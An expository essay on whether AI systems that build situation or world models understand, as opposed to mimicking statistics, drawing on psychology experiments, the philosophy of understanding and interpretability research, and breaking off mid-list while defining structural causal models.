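# Situation Models as a Criterion for Distinguishing Understanding from Statistical Mimicry in AI

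## Situation models, statistical mimicry and what a criterion must do

A situation model represents a particular state of affairs, including who and what is there, where, when and why. Psychologists began using the term in the 1980s for the model that readers build in their minds as they follow a text, in addition to their memory of its words. The idea has since become part of a dispute about artificial intelligence. People can agree on how well a program finishes sentences, chooses legal moves in a board game or gives directions across a city, and still disagree on whether it understands these tasks. One proposal is that it does if it builds a model of the situation that covers what is there, how it fits together and what would happen if something changed. The rival description is statistical mimicry, which means producing suitable outputs from regularities in past data without representing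 what the data are about.

Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, report a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language processing. Of 480 respondents, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some nontrivial sense, given enough data and computing power, and 49% disagreed.

They also describe a case in which a model predicted answers well with little understanding. The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task pairs a short argument with two statements and asks which one fits. In one item, the argument is that felons should have the vote, since someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The two statements are that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. BERT, an earlier language model, scored close to human level. A research group then noticed that single words in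 the statements, including "not", helped predict the correct choice. When the group altered the items so that these words no longer helped, BERT's score fell to roughly chance. Today's models are far stronger than BERT, so the episode is poor evidence about them. But it does show that a near-human score on a comprehension test can come from a method that involves very little comprehension, and that the score alone does not reveal this.

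### From Craik's small-scale models to the situation model

The idea that minds use inner models is older than AI research. The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik published it in 1943 in *The Nature of Explanation*, where he treated the nervous system as "a calculating machine capable of modelling or paralleling external events". Farnam Street's web essay of the same name reprints the passage in which he compares reasoning with the working of such machines. For Craik, a thinker reasons by translating an outside process into symbols, deriving further symbols from them, and translating the result back into action or into the recognition that a prediction has come true. An engineer can use this process to find out whether a bridge would hold without first building it.

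Craik did not think modelling was special to minds. Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like a tide, but it combines oscillations of various frequencies into a motion that rises and falls as the water does at a given place. Craik said the two share a "relation-structure", meaning that the machine works in the same way as the tide in the respects under consideration. An animal with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions in its head could try out alternatives and act on the best one.

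The British psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird turned the suggestion into a testable theory. *The Form and Function of Mental Models* (Johnson-Laird, 1981) begins with someone lost in the Hampton Court maze who comes to a turning for the second time. This person may picture turning right, recall the dead end down that alley, and go left. Another visitor may remember the rule that turning left at every opportunity leads out. Both go left, but only the first consults a model of the maze. The paper ends with what Johnson-Laird called a "conjectural flourish", the lasting idea that the psychological core of understanding anything, whether inflation, a mathematical proof or a divorce, is having a working model of it in the mind.

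Two 1983 books brought the idea into the study of reading, one by Johnson-Laird and one by Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch. According to *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998), many if not most cognitive psychologists had until then thought that comprehension meant constructing and retrieving a representation of the text itself. Van Dijk and Kintsch kept that representation and added another, the situation model. In a passage that Gernsbacher quotes, they defined it as "the cognitive representation of the events, actions, persons" and in general the situation that a text is about.

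Graesser and Zwaan set out the three levels of Kintsch's theory. The surface code preserves exact wording and syntax, which readers mostly keep only for the latest clause. The textbase holds propositions, the bare claims the text makes, without their wording. The situation model represents what the claims are about. The AURA Lab's web page on the theory illustrates the levels with two sentences: "The thief fled. The police gave chase." A reader soon forgets the words but remembers that someone fled and someone pursued. She also infers that the police are chasing the thief because of the theft, which neither sentence states.

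An earlier experiment most clearly illustrates the difference between the second and third levels. Bransford, Barclay and Franks (1972), in *Sentence memory*, read sentences aloud and later tested which ones their listeners recognised. One sentence was "Three turtles rested on a floating log, and a fish swam beneath them." Another replaced "on" with "beside". The test changed the last word from "them" (the turtles) to "it" (the log). People who had heard "on" often accepted the altered sentence as the one they had heard, while people who had heard "beside" rarely did.

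Memory for wording cannot explain this, because the same word changed in both cases. Memory for propositions cannot explain it either, because in both cases "the fish is beneath the turtles" became "the fish is beneath the log". The cases differ only in whether the change alters the scene. If the turtles are on the log, a fish beneath them is also beneath the log, so the old and new sentences describe the same arrangement. If the turtles are beside the log, the new sentence puts the fish in a different place. The listeners confused sentences that fitted the same scene, as one would expect if they had stored the scene.

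The result is less robust than its fame suggests. Jahn (2004) reproduced it only when the text signalled that the spatial relation mattered causally. People then built spatial models spontaneously from both written and spoken text. Rachev (2025), in a Bulgarian replication, found no significant effect like the one Bransford and colleagues reported, though a public database of replications classes the outcome as uninformative. The reasonable interpretation is that people model the parts of a scene that affect what happens and may neglect the rest, so a machine that lost track of an irrelevant detail would be doing no worse than people do.

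Johnson-Laird and Kannan Mani had tested the same distinction in a different way. Their subjects heard four-sentence descriptions of the positions of a spoon, a knife, a plate, a fork and a cup. Half of the descriptions fitted exactly one layout. In the other half, a single changed word left the order of the knife and plate open, so that two layouts fitted. In a surprise memory test, subjects then ranked four descriptions by their resemblance to the one they had heard: the original, a different description that followed from the same layout, and two foils with another meaning. Subjects ranked both correct descriptions above the foils on 88% of trials after hearing a description with one layout, but on only 58% after an ambiguous one. They remembered the exact wording better after ambiguous descriptions, ranking the original above its equivalent on 88% of trials, against 68% after descriptions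 with one layout. If people had only one kind of memory for a description, it is hard to see how ambiguity could make them worse at remembering meaning and better at remembering wording. Johnson-Laird's explanation is that subjects built a mental layout when they could and let the words go, but kept the words when the layout was ambiguous.

Text researchers typically distinguish at least five dimensions of a situation: time, space, cause, intention and protagonist. Zwaan and Radvansky illustrate them with a story about Peter, who takes the elevator to the fifth floor to talk to his professor, is anxious to hear what the professor thinks of his draft, and knocks on the office door. The professor looks up from his work. The reader sets up a mental token for Peter and links it to each "he" that refers to him (protagonist). She places the events in one building (space) and, since the grammar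 marks no jump, in one stretch of time. She attributes a goal to Peter and keeps it in mind until he reaches it (intention). She also infers that the professor looks up because of the knock, although the story only reports one event after the other (cause). On the theory Zwaan and Radvansky favour, a new event is easier to take in the more of these dimensions it shares with the relevant parts of the model so far.

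Reaction times support some of this. In an experiment by Glenberg, Meyer and Lindem, which Zwaan and Radvansky review, people read either that John put on his sweatshirt before going jogging or that he took it off. Two sentences later, they recognised the word "sweatshirt" more slowly if he had taken it off. The word appeared equally far back in both texts, but in the second version John had left the sweatshirt behind.

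By 1998 many researchers held that successful comprehension is the same thing as building a coherent situation model. Zwaan and Radvansky agree that all comprehension involves such models, but say that people can process some language without them. A proofreader can check spelling without following the story, and in one experiment people who read as proofreaders did not draw the inferences about motives that ordinary readers drew.

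### Situation models and world models

AI researchers more often speak of world models, which represent a domain's possible states and the general rules by which they change. Psychologists make a related distinction between a situation model and a schema, which is a stored pattern for a kind of occasion. In Zwaan and Radvansky's example, a restaurant schema contains the usual people, props and order of events, while a situation model represents one lunch with K. at Chez Pierre on a Thursday in October 1997. Readers use schemas to build situation models. Similarly, someone may know the rules of chess without knowing where the pieces stand in a particular game, and predicting what will happen in that game requires knowing both.

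Usage in AI blurs the line between situation models and world models. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes two senses of "world model" in recent work. One is a tool for understanding, which captures the entities, relations and mechanisms that a system needs to interpret the present situation. The other is a tool for prediction, which generates possible futures. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) deliberately require less than the second sense does. By their definition, a network can have a world model if it represents the current state of the world in some nontrivial way, even if it cannot simulate the results of actions. So when researchers report a "world model" of the board game Othello inside a network, they may have found a situation model that represents the position of the pieces at one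 point in one game. The proposal about understanding draws on both kinds of model. A situation model covers what is there and how it fits together, but working out what would happen if something changed requires rules that hold beyond the case at hand. Where the difference does not matter, "inner model" means either.

### Language models and what mimicry would be

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that might come next. During training, a computer feeds it text with a part hidden and adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability the model gives to the hidden word. The computer repeats this over enormous collections of text. Developers usually then train the network further for particular tasks or to match what users want. Mitchell and Krakauer describe the result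 of the first stage of training as an intricate statistical record of which words and phrases tend to go together in the text used.

Nothing in this procedure directly rewards a network for representing turtles or logs. Suppose a network is given the turtle sentence and then has to continue "The fish swam beneath the". It might rank "log" first because "log" often follows words like "floating" and "beneath" in past text. That completion is true if the turtles are on the log, but false, or at least unsupported, if they are beside it. A network that relied on the association would give the same answer in both cases, which is a pure form of statistical mimicry. A network with a model of the scene would change its answer when the scene changed.

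Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, turn this contrast into a measurement. Their stories have one character put an object, say a shovel, in one place and another character move it to a second place. A query such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the" follows, and they compute

log₂ [ p(correct word) / p(distractor) ]

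from the network's next-word probabilities. A value above zero counts as correct. Each story names both places twice, and the order of the mentions varies from story to story, which stops a network from scoring well by always favouring the place that came last. The design removes that one short cut. It cannot guarantee that there are no others.

Learning from statistics does not by itself make a system a mimic. Li and colleagues note that a network may superficially copy its training data, or it may come to model the processes that generated the data, because such a model would help it predict. They also point out that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of some features of the world, such as which capital goes with which country. The question is therefore what a system represents and uses once it has learned, whatever it learned from. There are also many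 possibilities between a pure copyist and a system with a full model. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) describes "bags of heuristics", large numbers of separate rules of thumb that are each right in a limited range of cases and need not form one consistent picture. A system that relies on such rules can still be correct in nearly every case anyone has tested.

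### A table that outscores a formula

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, offer a small example that isolates what people disagree about. Two systems predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP is a table of observations: one second, this distance; two seconds, that distance. EQUATION calculates the distance from a formula,

d = ½ g t²

where t is the time in seconds and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For two seconds this gives 19.6 metres. The formula ignores the resistance of the air, so for real objects it can be somewhat off where a measured entry is right. On one and the same test LOOK-UP answers 83% of the items correctly and EQUATION 76%.

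Two imaginary scientists accept these figures and disagree on what follows. Dr Benchmark holds that performance on the test partly or fully constitutes understanding, and gives the prize to LOOK-UP. Dr Decode treats the score as indirect evidence and prefers EQUATION, because its inner structure captures something about how the data come about: distance depends on the square of the time. No further run of the same test would bring them together. (The example is a relative of Ned Block's argument about look-up tables that imitate intelligence, and of John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man answers in Chinese by following a rule book.)

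Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode disagree about what kind of criterion a score supplies. A constitutive criterion states what understanding is. Meeting an evidential criterion only makes it more likely that a system understands. Dr Benchmark treats the score as constitutive, while Dr Decode treats it as evidence of something inside the system. Someone who thinks, like Dr Benchmark, that understanding consists in performance can still favour EQUATION over LOOK-UP by counting performance on new cases. At two and a half seconds, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP gives nothing if it has no entry for that time. The example therefore separates two kinds of criterion, but it does not show that understanding must lie in inner structure.

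The strength of the evidence a criterion provides depends on the probability that a system meets it if the system understands, divided by the probability that it meets it if the system does not. Suppose that nine in ten systems that understand arguments would pass a test, but that eight in ten mimics would also pass by relying on giveaway words. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system understands by only 9/8. If the testers remove the giveaway words and the pass rate among mimics falls to one in ten, a pass multiplies the odds by nine. These figures are invented, but the argument benchmark became better evidence in the same way when researchers removed its cues, because it became harder to pass without understanding.

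A constitutive claim has to meet stricter demands than an evidential one. A condition is necessary if nothing understands without meeting it, and sufficient if everything that meets it understands. On its strongest reading, Johnson-Laird's conjecture makes a working model both. Chen and colleagues mention the worry that a model may not be sufficient, since a person's brain might encode Newton's law of gravitation while she constantly misapplies it, and most people would hesitate to say that she understands the law. Someone with this worry can keep the model as a necessary condition and add that the system must use it. *Beyond World Models* (2025) denies that possessing a world model constitutes understanding, and also allows that AI systems may come to understand by entirely different mechanisms, in which case a model would not be necessary either. Even if some systems understand without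 a model and others have one without understanding, finding a model could still be good reason to raise one's estimate that a system understands.

### What would make a criterion useful

A useful criterion must separate the cases people want to separate, which include at least LOOK-UP and EQUATION. An account that treats these two exactly alike fails to distinguish memorizing answers from grasping how they fit together.

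Someone must also be able to apply the criterion. What constitutes understanding may differ from what we can use as evidence of it, since the candidates that sound most like understanding tend to be hard to observe. Nobody can directly observe a working model in Johnson-Laird's sense. Anyone with access to a network's probabilities can run the shovel test, but the result is less decisive. Applying a criterion also requires a definite question. Chen and colleagues recommend asking whether a system S understands a target T, with both specified. LOOK-UP may have a claim to understanding some narrow target, such as how far certain objects fell on certain occasions, but hardly any claim to understanding gravity.

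Understanding comes in degrees, so a yes-or-no criterion would misdescribe most of the interesting cases. On the view that understanding consists of having inner models, one model can be deeper than another because it contains more basic principles. Newton's laws of motion are deeper in this sense than Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which follow from them. Johnson-Laird makes a similar distinction within a single model. A person's model of a television set may include a beam of electrons that magnets deflect, which explains why a magnet near the screen distorts the picture. If she imagines the electrons as ball bearings and has no idea what magnetism is, that part of her model only simulates the set. He suggests that as people gain expertise, they replace such parts with ones that capture the principles.

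The last demand is that some systems must fail the criterion, which Li and colleagues found surprisingly difficult to ensure. A program could predict every board in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, but they see no use in saying that it has a model of the game. Examining a network's internal activity does not remove the difficulty. If investigators may use any translation, however complicated, to read a board position from that activity, they will find the board in almost any network that retains its input, because the translation itself can work out the position. Li and colleagues therefore admit only simple translations and check that the same simple translation would not have found the board in the raw input.

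Craik's own example, the tide predictor, raises a harder version of the problem. It was built to have the same relation-structure as the tide, and its answers depend on that structure. By Craik's definition it contains a model, and the translation from pulleys to water is not trivial. Yet few people would say that it understands tides. Those who hold that a model is sufficient for understanding can reply that it understands one narrow thing to a very small degree. Everyone else has to say what understanding requires that the machine lacks.

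## The view that understanding consists in modelling the situation

The argument for this view is that understanding something means grasping how its parts are related. An inner model of a situation preserves those relations because the model's parts are related to one another in the same way. A system that has and uses such a model therefore understands the situation, to the degree that the model is accurate and complete.

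Philosophers widely accept that understanding involves grasping connections. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, collect versions of this idea, including Wittgenstein's description of understanding as "seeing connections" and Jonathan Kvanvig's view that it means grasping the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information. This explains how someone can know a great deal about a subject without understanding it, as when a pupil has memorised the date of every battle in a war but has no idea why one led to the next.

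Showing that a system grasps relations is harder than showing that it preserves them. A railway map, for example, preserves the order of the stations without grasping it. Proponents of the view try to account for this difference by requiring that the system itself use the model, so the view depends heavily on what counts as use.

### Preserving structure and guiding behaviour

The psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L.A. Paul (2023) supplied the definition that others in this debate often quote. In *From task structures to world models*, they ask what language models know. They avoid the word "understanding" because it has several meanings and less formal theory behind it, though they end by asking whether their account could help to analyse it. They grant language models "instrumental knowledge", an ability to perform many tasks by working out what kind of task a text poses.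 They contrast this with "worldly knowledge", which a person has when she uses a model of the world to grasp what a statement is about.

Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose the ball on the box in all ten attempts. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it chose the cube on the sphere in eight out of ten. The two questions describe the same arrangement, so a system that answered from a model of shapes and forces should answer both alike. They suggest that GPT-4 may have compared how plausible the phrases were, which works less well for rare wordings than for common ones. Two questions to one old model prove little in general, but they illustrate the difference between modelling a situation and relying on how it is worded.

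The later, published version of the paper, which Chen and colleagues quote, describes world models as "structure-preserving, behaviorally efficacious representations" of the things, relations and processes in the real world. A representation preserves structure if relations and changes in the world have counterparts among the symbols that stand for the world. It is behaviourally efficacious if operations on those symbols guide what the system does. The University of Basel's *Towards a Computational Model of Reality* lists both conditions and adds that a causal link must connect each symbol with the thing it stands for. Without this third condition, a pattern that matched the world by coincidence would count as representing it.

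### The correspondence condition on a line of five positions

Suppose a counter stands on a line of five positions, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. A player moves it one step left or right. Walls stop it at both ends, so a move right from 5 leaves it at 5. Let s be the counter's position, a the move, and T(s, a) the resulting position.

A system hears the moves but cannot see the counter. It stores a number m, which is 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. On hearing "right" it adds 10, and on hearing "left" it subtracts 10, but it never goes above 40 or below 0. Let U(m, a) be the number after this update. To read a position off the number, divide by 10 and add 1, so that r(m) = m/10 + 1. The model corresponds in structure to the line if, for every number m and every move a,

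r(U(m, a)) = T(r(m), a)

On the left side of the equation, the system updates its model, and someone then reads the position from it. On the right side, the counter starts at the position the model gave, the world changes, and someone looks at where the counter is. If m is 20, the model places the counter at 3. A move right changes m to 30, which reads as 4, and a real counter moved right from 3 also ends at 4. If m is 40, a move right changes neither m nor the counter's position. The equation holds for all ten combinations of number and move. Mathematicians call a mapping that preserves structure in this way a homomorphism.

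A table could give the same answers for every starting position and every sequence of up to ten moves, but it would need 10,230 entries and would not cover sequences of eleven moves. The model needs only a starting number and one short rule to handle sequences of any length.

The equation is too easy to satisfy if r can be anything. A tape that records only the starting position and the moves also satisfies it if r replays the whole game, so r must be limited to simple translations here too, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require.

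The example also gives "accurate" and "complete" a definite meaning. If the model leaves out the walls at 0 and 40, it still passes eight of the ten checks, failing only when the counter is pushed against a wall. But after one push against the right wall, every later reading is one too high until the counter meets a wall again. So a model can get most single steps right and still have the counter's position wrong for most of a long game.

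Completeness is how much of the situation the model covers. If the counter has a colour, a model without colours is incomplete but still tracks the position perfectly. Other omissions prevent the model from correctly updating the details it does include. Suppose a model records only whether the counter is in the left part of the line (positions 1 and 2) or in the right part. A move right from 1 keeps the counter in the left part, while a move right from 2 takes it out. The model is in the same state before both moves, so no update rule can get both right.

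Accuracy and completeness do not give a single ranking of models. One model may include the counter's colour but not the walls, and another the walls but not the colour, so neither is better in every respect. Holders of this view who say that understanding comes in degrees can therefore rank some pairs of systems, but they cannot rank all of them without deciding which parts of the situation matter more.

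Real situations involve chance, and a system rarely sees everything. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the general case as a transition function,

p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

which gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. If one move in ten fails, a counter moved right from 3 reaches 4 with probability 0.9 and stays at 3 with probability 0.1, and an accurate model must yield the same two probabilities. A second function gives the probability of each observation in a given state. A system that cannot observe the state directly has to infer it from the history of what it has seen and done, as the system beside the line does. Neuroscientists have tried a similar approach with brains. A University of Freiburg report describes work that pairs each state of a task with a state of the brain and studies the transitions between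 the pairs. On the line there are 25 possible pairs of position and number. If the system starts out right and its model is accurate, only five of them ever occur.

### Three tiers of understanding in one network

Beckmann and Queloz apply the view to trained networks, drawing on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute internally. They distinguish three tiers of understanding, each of which depends on a different kind of internal organisation and needs different evidence.

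*Conceptual understanding* connects the many appearances of one thing. A network has it when a single internal pattern, called a feature, responds to that thing however a text or picture presents it. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. It responded to photographs of the bridge and to descriptions in several languages, and it reached its strongest activity only for this bridge. These two findings rule out a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. To test whether the model uses the feature, the researchers held its activity at ten times the normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz require all three kinds of evidence, because a pattern could track the bridge closely without affecting what the network does.

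*State-of-the-world understanding* connects features into facts. Some facts are fixed, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and a network can store them as links between features. Others change from moment to moment, so the network must revise its representation as it goes. Beckmann and Queloz's main example of changing facts is a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the position on the board from the network's activity. A representation like this is a situation model, and the evidence for one has to show that it follows the changes and that altering it alters the network's output to match.

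*Principled understanding* connects many facts through the rule that generates them. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap round after 112 as hours do on a clock, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. The network soon got every training example right but did poorly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers found that the network turned each number into an angle, so that 55 became 55/113 of a full turn, and added numbers by adding rotations. A rotation of 126/113 of a turn ends at the same point as one of 13/113, so the network needed no separate rule for wrapping round.

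To see what each part contributed, the researchers disabled the rotation mechanism at various points in training, and in a separate test disabled everything else. The mechanism had formed before the network's scores on new sums peaked, so for a time the network contained the principle while memorised answers still interfered with it. Anyone judging by scores alone would have dated the change too late. This supports examining a system's internals, but it also shows that a system can contain a good model that has little effect on its answers.

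In the example of the counter on the line, state-of-the-world understanding corresponds to the stored number, and principled understanding to the rule for updating it. A system could have either without the other. A list of the counter's correct positions throughout one game contains no rule, and a system with the rule but the wrong starting number will misplace the counter.

Beckmann and Queloz describe each language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, and they do not conclude that the models understand in all cases. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, others work out its last digit, and together they produce 95. In tests of logical reasoning, researchers found a mechanism that correctly tracked the form of an argument, but mechanisms that responded to the plausibility of the content sometimes overrode it. The mechanisms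 can be partly separated. When Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model whose exact settings mattered little to its average performance, the model lost much of its ability to recite texts and answer factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning mostly survived.

Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people use shortcuts too, but they see a difference in people's ability to override a shortcut and look for a simpler explanation that covers more cases. They advise asking which mechanisms handle a given task in a given model, rather than whether language models as a class understand. This makes the criterion harder to apply than its short statement suggests, because finding a good model somewhere in a network does not show that the network used it for a particular answer.

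### Mitchell and LeCun

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* that human understanding seems to depend on "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work", which capture causal structure and yield predictions. Such a model is compressed because it is much smaller than a record of the cases it covers, and simulatable because it can be run forward to find out what would happen. Its causal structure represents what makes things happen, not only what tends to occur together.

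Mitchell gives an example of a system without such a model. Researchers trained a network to play the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bats a ball against bricks. It played very well, but its performance collapsed when they moved the paddle up by a few pixels, a change that a person who had learned the game would hardly have noticed. She argues that the network had learned rules about patterns of pixels and had no concept of a paddle, a ball or a brick.

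She also adopts a scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, which orders models by the questions they can be used to answer. The scale for models of the solar system is as follows.

| Model | What a user can find out with it |
|---|---|
| Look-up table | Only the answers stored in it |
| Map | Which planet is closest to the Sun |
| Orrery (a mechanical model with moving planets) | Where Mercury and Earth will stand relative to each other tomorrow |
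| Simulator of gravity | How Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier |

An orrery's structure corresponds to the motion of the planets, much as the stored number corresponds to the counter, but it cannot show how the planets would move if the Sun were heavier. So a model that meets the correspondence condition for the changes that normally happen may still fail to predict the effects of other changes. Mitchell places language models' ability to follow who does what in a story at about the level of the orrery. When she wrote, she knew of little evidence that language models contained detailed causal simulators.

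In her earlier paper with Krakauer, she traced the same progress in the history of astronomy. Ptolemy predicted the planets' positions with circles that moved on circles, Kepler replaced these with ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses by gravity. But Mitchell and Krakauer left open whether statistical correlations on a huge scale might amount to a new, nonhuman kind of understanding. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously can treat causal models as the human form of understanding, but not as necessary for every form.

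Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants machines to have world models and doubts that language models can supply them. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun told an audience in Paris in July 2026 that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but will not lead to real intelligence. He argued that a small child learns more about how things work by looking around than the largest chatbot can learn from all the text on the internet. His new company, AMI, is trying to build systems that learn to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning had earlier written that a system trained on language alone could not come close to human intelligence, even if it were trained "until the heat death of the universe".

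Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, looks for the same thing in a machine and thinks language models already have it. In a passage that Mitchell quotes, he calls text "a projection of the world" and says that a network trained to predict it learns a compressed, abstract and usable representation of people and their circumstances. Zhu explains how this could happen. Texts describe actions and their results, so predicting the next word sometimes means predicting what an action will cause ("she dropped the glass and it ...") and sometimes inferring the action from its result ("the glass lay in pieces because she had ..."). A network can learn from such sentences without anyone labelling them as lessons about the world.

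Neither argument is conclusive. Children receive richer information than text provides, which suggests that text is a poorer source, but not that a network can build nothing from it. Yildirim and Paul argue that a network too small to memorise its training text must compress it, and that one good way to do so is to recover the processes that produced the text. They add that there are many other ways to compress, and in 2023 they called it a "leap of faith" to suppose that language models find this one. Their evidence from ordinary text was weak. In one study, distances between colours inside language models correlated at only about 0.2 with those people perceive, even though people write about colour a great deal. The models were small by today's standards, and Yildirim and Paul expected larger ones to do better.

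LeCun and Sutskever can therefore agree on what a machine needs but disagree on whether language models have it. This somewhat favours the criterion, because evidence could resolve their disagreement. However, Mitchell and Zhu do not mean quite the same thing by a world model. Zhu counts anything a system has learned about how its environment is built, what state it is in or how it changes, as long as this helps the system to interpret, predict or decide. A network could easily meet that definition but fail Mitchell's.

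### A model that does no work

Critics object that a system might contain a model that doesn't affect anything. For example, a system could update its number correctly with every move of the counter but take all its answers from a lookup table. The number would satisfy the correspondence equation but wouldn't explain any of the answers. The same problem arises with the person whose brain encodes Newton's law but who keeps misapplying it.

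Yildirim and Paul's second condition excludes such cases, and it suggests a test. An experimenter changes the stored number from 20 to 40, leaves the counter at 3, and asks the system where the counter is. The system will answer 5 if it relies on the number and 3 if it relies on the table. The experiments on the bridge feature and on the Othello network follow the same plan.

Chen and colleagues ask whether this condition tacitly assumes the rival view that understanding is a matter of ability. The condition does bring behaviour into the definition, but it requires only that the behaviour be connected to the model, not that it succeed. A system that relies on the model without walls gives wrong answers after a collision, but they are wrong in exactly the way the model predicts, so the system passes the test for use despite scoring badly. A defender can therefore accept the condition without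 making the quality of performance part of what understanding is.

A harder case is a system that uses a model of the situation, but not in the way understanding requires. Beckmann and Queloz consider a climate model in which no variable stands for a jet stream, although a meteorologist could pick out jet streams from its numbers. Nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams, so we need a reason to say that a network understands a board that researchers have decoded from its activity. They reply that the Othello network stores the board in a simple form and that altering the stored board alters its moves. The simple form does distinguish the network from the climate model. The effect on output is less decisive, because shifting the winds that make up a simulated jet stream would also shift the simulated storms.

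The climate model seems to have no part that uses its representation of the jet stream to choose what to do. Mitchell raises the same issue about maps and orreries, which help only a user who can read them, and she regards it as an open scientific question what plays the user's role inside a brain or a machine. The later stages of processing in the Othello network are at least a candidate, since they use the stored board to select a move. The tide predictor's pen draws a curve, but the harbour master acts on it. Anyone who concludes from this that the tide predictor does not use its model has to explain why a language model printing words on a screen is different. Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024) say in *LLMs don't know anything* that it is no different, since a language model is a tool and "the map does not know the way home".

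### How much of a model is enough

Chen and colleagues also note that proponents of the view have yet to say how abstract, accurate and coherent a model must be, whether it must connect with the system's other knowledge, and whether it is enough for the model to guide behaviour in a narrow set of tasks.

One reply is that these questions assume a threshold, which is unnecessary if understanding is a matter of degree. Yildirim and Paul measure the extent of worldly knowledge by how fine-grained a model is. A coarse simulation is enough to predict whether spilled water will run left or right, but predicting its exact path takes a finer one. Since detailed models take more computation to run, they expect people and machines alike to model only as much detail as their tasks make worthwhile. They describe work by Mark Ho and colleagues in which a planner finding its way through a maze represents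 only the walls that affect its route. The resulting model may be as good as any for reaching the exit, even though it is a poor map of the whole maze.

How much a system needs to model also depends on what it can find out by looking. SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s described in Quanta Magazine, answered questions about a tabletop of blocks and pyramids using a model its makers had written by hand. Such models could not cope with more realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, saying that "the world is its own best model". A robot that can check where a wall is has less need to remember its position. But looking reveals only what is there now. For agents that plan further ahead, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that the better an agent performs and the more complex the goals it can achieve,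 the more accurate the model of its environment it must have learned.

In *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, the philosopher Renne Pesonen goes further and drops accuracy as the standard, arguing that we should judge mental models as scientists judge theirs, by whether they are adequate for a purpose. Scientific models leave out much of what they describe and add things that are not there, and this simplification often makes them useful for explanation. This fits the case of the falling object, where a formula that leaves out air resistance seems to involve more understanding than a table with more accurate figures. If so, "to the degree that the model is accurate" has to mean something like accuracy about the relations that matter, rather than simply more correct numbers.

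Different purposes can also require different models within one system. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) distinguishes representations that help to predict what will happen next from representations that keep only what the current goal requires. A system told to put a cup in a box may track the cup and ignore the spoon beside it. If it then gives no sensible answer to a question about the spoon, that shows a gap in its model of the table, but not in its model of the task.

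This makes the criterion usable, but someone still has to choose which purposes count. LOOK-UP's table is fully adequate for answering the questions stored in it. To deny that LOOK-UP understands falling objects, we have to include cases outside the table among the purposes, and neither the table nor the formula determines how far outside those cases should lie.

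## The view that the model must answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals

One way to decide which purposes count is to ask whether a system could work out how things would go if conditions were different. Woodward (1997), a philosopher of science, developed this idea for explanations. A physicist can derive the strength of an electric field from a law and the actual conditions. The derivation shows both that the field was to be expected and how it would change if the conditions changed. Woodward said such explanations answer "what if things had been different" questions. Chen and colleagues apply his idea to understanding. On this account, "seeing how things are connected" is a metaphor for being able to anticipate whether and how a change in one part of a system would affect the other parts.

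This explains why EQUATION seems to understand falling objects better than LOOK-UP, although LOOK-UP scores higher. On the Moon, g is about 1.6 metres per second squared, so an object falls 3.2 metres in two seconds instead of 19.6. Changing one number in EQUATION gives this answer, but LOOK-UP contains no number for gravity. Because EQUATION ignores air, it gives no answer about a fall through a thicker atmosphere. Understanding comes in degrees on this account too, since one system may be able to answer a wider range of such questions than another.

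Woodward's idea requires the ability to answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals, and does not mention an inner model. But people who think understanding consists in having a model can use his idea to say what kind of model they mean. A simulator of gravity would qualify, but an orrery would not.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divided questions about a system into three rungs, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) illustrate with medical examples in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Observational questions are about what one can infer from an observation, such as what a symptom reveals about a disease. Interventional questions are about the effects of an action, such as whether taking an aspirin will relieve a patient's headache. Counterfactual questions are about how a particular case would have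 turned out if something had been different, such as whether a headache that went away after the patient took an aspirin would have gone away without it.

A structural causal model gives all these questions an exact meaning. It consists of

- background variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- the variables that the model accounts for;
- an equation for each of these, which computes its value from other variables;
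- a probability for each combination of background values.

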